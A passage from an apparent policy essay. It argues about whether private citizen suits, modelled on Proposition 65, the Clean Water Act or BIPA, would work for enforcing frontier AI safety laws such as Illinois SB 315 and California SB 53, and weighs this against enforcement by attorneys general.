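All five laws apply to far more companies than the frontier statutes do. About 19,000 facilities hold the main type of Clean Water Act permit, and almost any sizeable business that sells goods in California has to think about Proposition 65. Illinois's SB 315 covers perhaps a dozen developers.

Lawyers could not make a living from suing a dozen developers the way they do under Proposition 65. The four busiest Proposition 65 plaintiff groups in 2018 settled for about $19,500 on average. One settlement of that size a year with each of twelve developers would raise $234,000, less than a quarter of the assumed cost of a single contested case over a late report. Large developers could also afford to fight weak claims, and would have good reason to, because a reputation for settling would attract more such claims.

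The small number of defendants would discourage lawyers from filing many small cases, but under a law modelled on BIPA it would not protect developers from a few enormous ones. Lawyers would multiply the payment owed to each user by the number of users, so one developer with 100 million American users could face a larger claim than every restaurant in Illinois.

It also weakens a traditional argument for citizen suits. Congress let the public enforce pollution laws partly because officials could not watch thousands of factories, but an attorney general's office can read a dozen safety frameworks. An office that supervises only a few important companies may still be slow or reluctant to confront them, as the Irish authority was with Meta, an important employer in Dublin. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the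 state. Bonta has sued OpenAI, so he is evidently willing to act, but a later attorney general may not be.
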